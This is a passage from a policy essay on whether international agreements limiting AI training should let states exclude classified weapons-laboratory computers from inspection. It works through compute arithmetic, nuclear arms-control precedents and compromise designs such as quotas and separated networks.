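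Checking what the chips do is much harder. The laboratory would log off its computers for the visit, so it would have to give inspectors other evidence that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six possible sources of such evidence, including security features in the chips, devices attached to them and interviews with staff. They expect that states could get around the chip-based and device-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

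| Clause | What the state declares | What inspectors see | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| List written by the state | 10,000 chips, or none | The listed chips, if they select them | The listed chips did permitted work or left the list according to the rules |
| American-style exclusion | 10,000 chips, perhaps fewer | The declared chips, under restrictions if necessary | The declaration is accurate for the chips it covers |
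| Exclusion arranged with the inspectorate | All 55,000, with 40,000 outside inspection and dates for the switching 5,000 | The open chips at any time; the others as they enter and leave the classified network | The most computing that could have escaped inspection |
| Declared total with managed access | All 55,000 | Every hall, with secrets covered | The number and type of chips; their use only as far as other evidence allows |

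Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses, checking for undeclared uses at known data centres, and checking for hidden data centres. A state-written list or an American-style exclusion would put the 45,000 missing chips in the same position as a hidden data centre, even though everyone knows where the laboratory is. Under the other two clauses, the chips would be part of a known data centre whose uses are uncertain, so inspectors would at least know how large a violation could be.

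### What 40,000 excluded chips could train

A simple formula gives the size of a training run:

training compute = chips × speed × utilisation × time

Speed is the peak number of operations that one chip can perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. For 40,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, 35 percent utilisation and 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the result is:

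40,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation for a small cluster, which they call realistic but optimistic. That assumption would raise the result to about 1.6 × 10^26.

Either figure exceeds the threshold in California's law on advanced AI, SB 53. The text published by Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Training such a model is legal, but the developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, according to the National Law Review. An analysis by a committee of the California Assembly lists an exemption for "lawful activity of the federal government" among the amendments to the bill, so a federal weapons laboratory would probably have no duties under the law. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier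 AI laws that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Federal proposals go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would let a new regulator in the Department of Commerce block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A model that a laboratory trained and kept on its own classified network might never count as released. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, describes another draft bill, which he attributes to the AI company Anthropic, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He says it would set its threshold at 10^25 operations, which he thinks is too low.

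Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numerical limits: the treaty by Scher and colleagues, the "pause button" proposal by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table applies the formula to each limit, again with 35 percent utilisation.

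| Training operations | Where the number appears | Time needed by 40,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues (approval and monitoring) | 12 minutes | 4 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues (ban) | 20 hours | 370 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act (notification); Al Ramiah and colleagues (ban); Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (licensing) | 8 days | 3,700 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 (transparency) | 83 days | 37,000 |
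| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues, Aguirre (ban) | 2.3 years | 370,000 |

Miotti and colleagues also propose a ban based on processing speed, set at 10^19 operations per second, and Aguirre proposes one at 10^20. The classified machine would perform 4 × 10^19 at full speed, so it would exceed the first limit but not the second.

The last column shows how many chips an agreement could exempt from monitoring. To rule out a run of 10^24 operations in 90 days, inspectors could leave no more than about 370 chips unmonitored in the whole country. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit is nearly 37,000. A government willing to spend a year on the run would need only about a quarter as many chips.

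Scher and Thiergart propose a similar calculation for individual data centres. The operator would record what its chips did, let inspectors check the record, and show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for a violation. They warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A government would therefore have to count all its excluded computers, including those of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, against the tolerable number. The laboratory's 5,000 switching chips could perform 10^25 operations on their own in 66 days.

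These figures are for a laboratory that stopped its weapons simulations, which it would be reluctant to do for three months. But a fixed exclusion would become more valuable over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a 90-day run on the same 40,000 chips two years from now would achieve what takes nearly 10^27 operations today. Members would therefore have to review the size of any exclusion regularly, just as California already requires an annual review of the definitions in SB 53.

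### Where the nuclear comparison holds

Large AI computers are about as hard to hide as other industrial plants. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, calculate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need far more cooling equipment than an ordinary building of the same size. They cite a test in which software that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and none of the smaller ones. The laboratory's classified machine would draw about 40 megawatts, so rival governments would probably know that a very large computer was there. Inspectors have long been in a similar position with weapons plants, which do secret work at publicly known locations.

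Outsiders would learn less about the 5,000 switching chips. They need about five megawatts, which could easily go unnoticed amid the power used by a weapons laboratory's other computers and heavy equipment. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) think analysts could roughly estimate a site's computing from a good measurement of its energy use, but that such estimates may reveal only large violations. Power use would not reliably show whether a machine was simulating a warhead or training a language model.

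States have also agreed to disclose details of sites at least as sensitive as a computer hall. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Scher and colleagues point out that the 1991 START treaty included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. A government could similarly tell other members, in confidence, where a classified computer is and how many chips it has.

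In both nuclear and AI inspections, evidence that a state is complying may also help its enemies. Harack and colleagues call this the central political challenge for some of the AI agreements they examine. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, writes in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that monitoring a large AI cluster might show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Daley adds that a government must consider what a rival could infer from the stored data years later, with better AI.

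### Where it fails

The nuclear exclusions protect work that the NPT allows, so inspectors lose little by staying out. A limit on AI training, however, would bind the same states that claimed the exclusion. If the United States and China both promised not to train models above a certain size, a forbidden run at a weapons laboratory would be a breach, and the exclusion would keep inspectors from finding it. The nuclear equivalent would be a comprehensive safeguards agreement that let a non-nuclear-weapon state keep inspectors out of any plant it chose. The IAEA does not offer this, and even for submarine fuel, a state has to agree terms with the agency.

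An exclusion also makes it harder to draw conclusions from a refusal. Baker and colleagues note that when a state will not cooperate with inspectors, other states can presume it has something to hide, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can also make non-cooperation a breach in itself. Neither is possible if the agreement gives the state a right to refuse. A laboratory hiding a forbidden training run could use the same clause as one protecting a warhead simulation.

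A laboratory can change what its chips are used for without moving them. To turn civil plutonium into a bomb, a government has to transport, process and machine it, and an inspector might find material missing at each stage. To change the use of the laboratory's 5,000 switching chips, staff only have to connect them to another network and load different data. After three months of forbidden training, the same chips are still in the same racks, so counting them would not reveal the training. The trained model is also easy to copy and carry away, for example to a company or an army that has no exclusion of its own. Daley argues that a regime that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

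Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in comparisons with arms control. The first is that the same AI chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin, a nerve agent, has no civil use. Inspectors would therefore have to judge whether an AI capability was dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance. The second is that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work.

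How much these differences matter depends on what members must do under the agreement. If they only have to count chips, leaving out the laboratory's 45,000 secret and switching chips would lower the American total by less than half a percent, which is too little for any rival to change its plans. But in a country with 200,000 chips, the same 45,000 would be more than a fifth of the total.

Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China may carry out any large training run, provided they declare it in advance and accept monitoring. The agreement is meant to prevent surprises, but an excluded laboratory could still produce one. Exclusions would weaken a limit on training most, because a state that obeyed the limit would hold back while its rival trained in secret. Baker and colleagues warn that such one-sided restraint could put a state at a strategic disadvantage.

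### Broad exclusion as the price of joining

Supporters of a broad exclusion can argue that without one, the countries with the most AI compute would stay out of an AI agreement. These countries also have nuclear weapons, and the United States took a national security exclusion in its IAEA safeguards agreement even though that agreement did not restrict its weapons programme.

The nuclear test talks of 1963, which Daley describes, are a precedent. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required inspections on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection. It still banned tests in the atmosphere,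 under water and in space, and Baker finds no clear case of a state violating a test ban treaty. An AI agreement that left out weapons laboratories could similarly be worth having because it would cover commercial data centres, which hold far more chips.

Governments would also come to the talks used to excluding defence and national security from their AI rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that such exclusions, like the one in the EU's AI Act, recur across its sample. The survey leaves defence out of its count because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, so a researcher cannot tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

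Supporters can also cite Baker's argument that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA inspected research reactors before it inspected whole national programmes, and the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that gives members the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The American nuclear exclusion gives members no such power, because only the government that benefits from it can decide to use it less. An exclusion that lapsed after five years unless all members renewed it would come closer to what Baker recommends.

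### The case for no exclusion

An exclusion written for American laboratories would also be available to China, Russia and every other member. If each government decided for itself what counted as national security, any of them could put a large AI cluster under military ownership and stop declaring it. An exclusion of unknown size would also give the United States and China good reason to assume the other was hiding chips. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume this even if both willingly submitted chips for monitoring.

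A training limit would also make excluded chips more valuable, since they would be the only ones on which a government could train a larger model undetected. An exclusion that covers 45,000 chips when a government signs might cover ten times as many a few years later. Satellites might show the new buildings, but if the exclusion were read the way the United States reads its nuclear one, inspectors would have no right to ask about them.

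Others object to military exemptions in general. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* argues that the national security exceptions in most international agreements create "a safe harbor for the military's use of AI". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a system to monitor and verify the computing that countries use to develop military AI. The paper hypothesizes that the amount of computing is more closely related to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally. If so, an exclusion for military computers would exempt the cases in which a limit on computing works best. But a weapons laboratory that mostly simulates explosions may not be typical of military AI.

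The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments would join without an exclusion and whether weapons laboratories would ever train very large models. Nobody can answer the first question until governments negotiate. On the second, the American laboratories say publicly that they run companies' models and train smaller ones of their own, so an exclusion today would mostly cover computing capacity that they do not use for frontier training. A broad exclusion is therefore easy to defend in an agreement that only counts chips, but much harder to defend alongside a ban on training at 10^24 or 10^25 operations, because the classified machine could exceed such a limit in just over a week.

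### Middle courses

The most obvious compromise is to declare the location and size of a classified computer but not its use. Rivals can already estimate much of this from satellite images, and the American laboratories publish it. For the invented laboratory, inspectors would know that the classified machine could perform about 1.1 × 10^26 training operations every 90 days, but not whether it had done so. That would be enough for an agreement that counts chips. Under an agreement that limits training, other members would at least know how much training could go unchecked.

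Members could also limit the gap by giving each country a quota of excluded chips. If the training limit were 10^26 operations, the quota could be about 9,000 chips, which would perform just under that many operations in a year of continuous use. The quota would have to cover all of a country's secret computers together. The hypothetical laboratory would then have to accept some monitoring of at least 31,000 of its classified chips, or replace them with hardware unsuitable for AI. A limit of 10^24 operations would allow a quota of only about 90 chips, too few to be much use to a weapons laboratory.

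Changes to the hardware might reduce inspectors' need to see what a machine is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a machine into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The machine could still run a finished language model, which sends out little more than text, but could not efficiently train a large one, which requires chips to exchange far more data. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. This would suit a classified machine that mainly answered questions with a commercial model, but not one that ran large weapons simulations, which also need fast connections between chips.

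Another option is to keep open and secret computers in different places, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. They also advise against mixing AI chips with other computers that use a lot of power, because inspectors could then no longer learn much from the electricity meter. START similarly forbade keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites. The invented laboratory could move its 10,000 open chips to a building outside the security fence, where inspectors could visit without going near anything secret. It would have to decide whether to put the other 5,000 inside or outside the fence, and would lose some flexibility.

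Laboratory staff could provide evidence that inspectors cannot collect. Scher and colleagues propose protecting people who report violations, and offering them asylum if necessary, partly because foreign intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside military facilities. But a weapons scientist who described a classified training run to foreigners could go to prison under existing secrecy laws. A government would have to create a legal way to report the violation without revealing the weapons data. Baker and colleagues favour narrow, confidential reports of this kind, but say the reports' effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about the violation and how loyal those people were.

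Daley recommends testing any monitoring method for leaks before governments accept it. The inspected state should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says this does not prove that a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile government. Daley thinks some leakage is unavoidable, so even a well-designed compromise would require weapons laboratories to accept some risk.

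### Commercial data centres with classified sections

Classified work also takes place on companies' systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract to provide its models for classified use, with help from OpenAI engineers who have security clearances. The National Nuclear Security Administration has a classified cloud service from Amazon. If governments excluded every data centre that did some classified work, they could leave many ordinary commercial chips unmonitored.

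The American list of facilities eligible for nuclear inspection offers a better model. It includes the Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina but excludes the areas connected with tritium rods. Similarly, if a weapons laboratory rented a locked hall containing 8,000 of the 100,000 chips in a company's data centre, the government could declare the data centre and exclude only that hall. Inspectors could then check the other 92,000 chips and would know that a closed area existed.

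A declaration for a data centre should give more detail than the Westinghouse entry. The 8,000 chips in the locked hall could perform about 2.2 × 10^25 training operations in 90 days, more than several of the proposed limits allow, so inspectors would want to know how many chips the hall contained. They could roughly check the declared number by metering the hall's power supply from the corridor, since the hall is inside a declared data centre. A separate building drawing the same power, about eight megawatts, would be hard to identify by satellite.

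The comparison with a fuel factory works less well for the boundary between the open and closed areas. Nuclear material has to pass through a door or a pipe, where an inspector can weigh or measure it, but data passes through a cable, probably encrypted, and the 92,000 commercial chips could help with a secret training run without leaving their halls. The agreement would therefore have to require separate networks or a slow, monitored connection between them. If the company separated classified from commercial work only by software, on the same chips, there would be no closed area to exclude. The government would have to move the classified work to its own hardware or ask for an exclusion that covered the whole site.

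Competitors would have good reason to oppose an exclusion for the whole site. A company could avoid inspection of 100,000 chips by renting 8,000 of them to a weapons laboratory, while its rivals at home and abroad had to accept inspection of all their chips. Japan and West Germany made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections in 1967.
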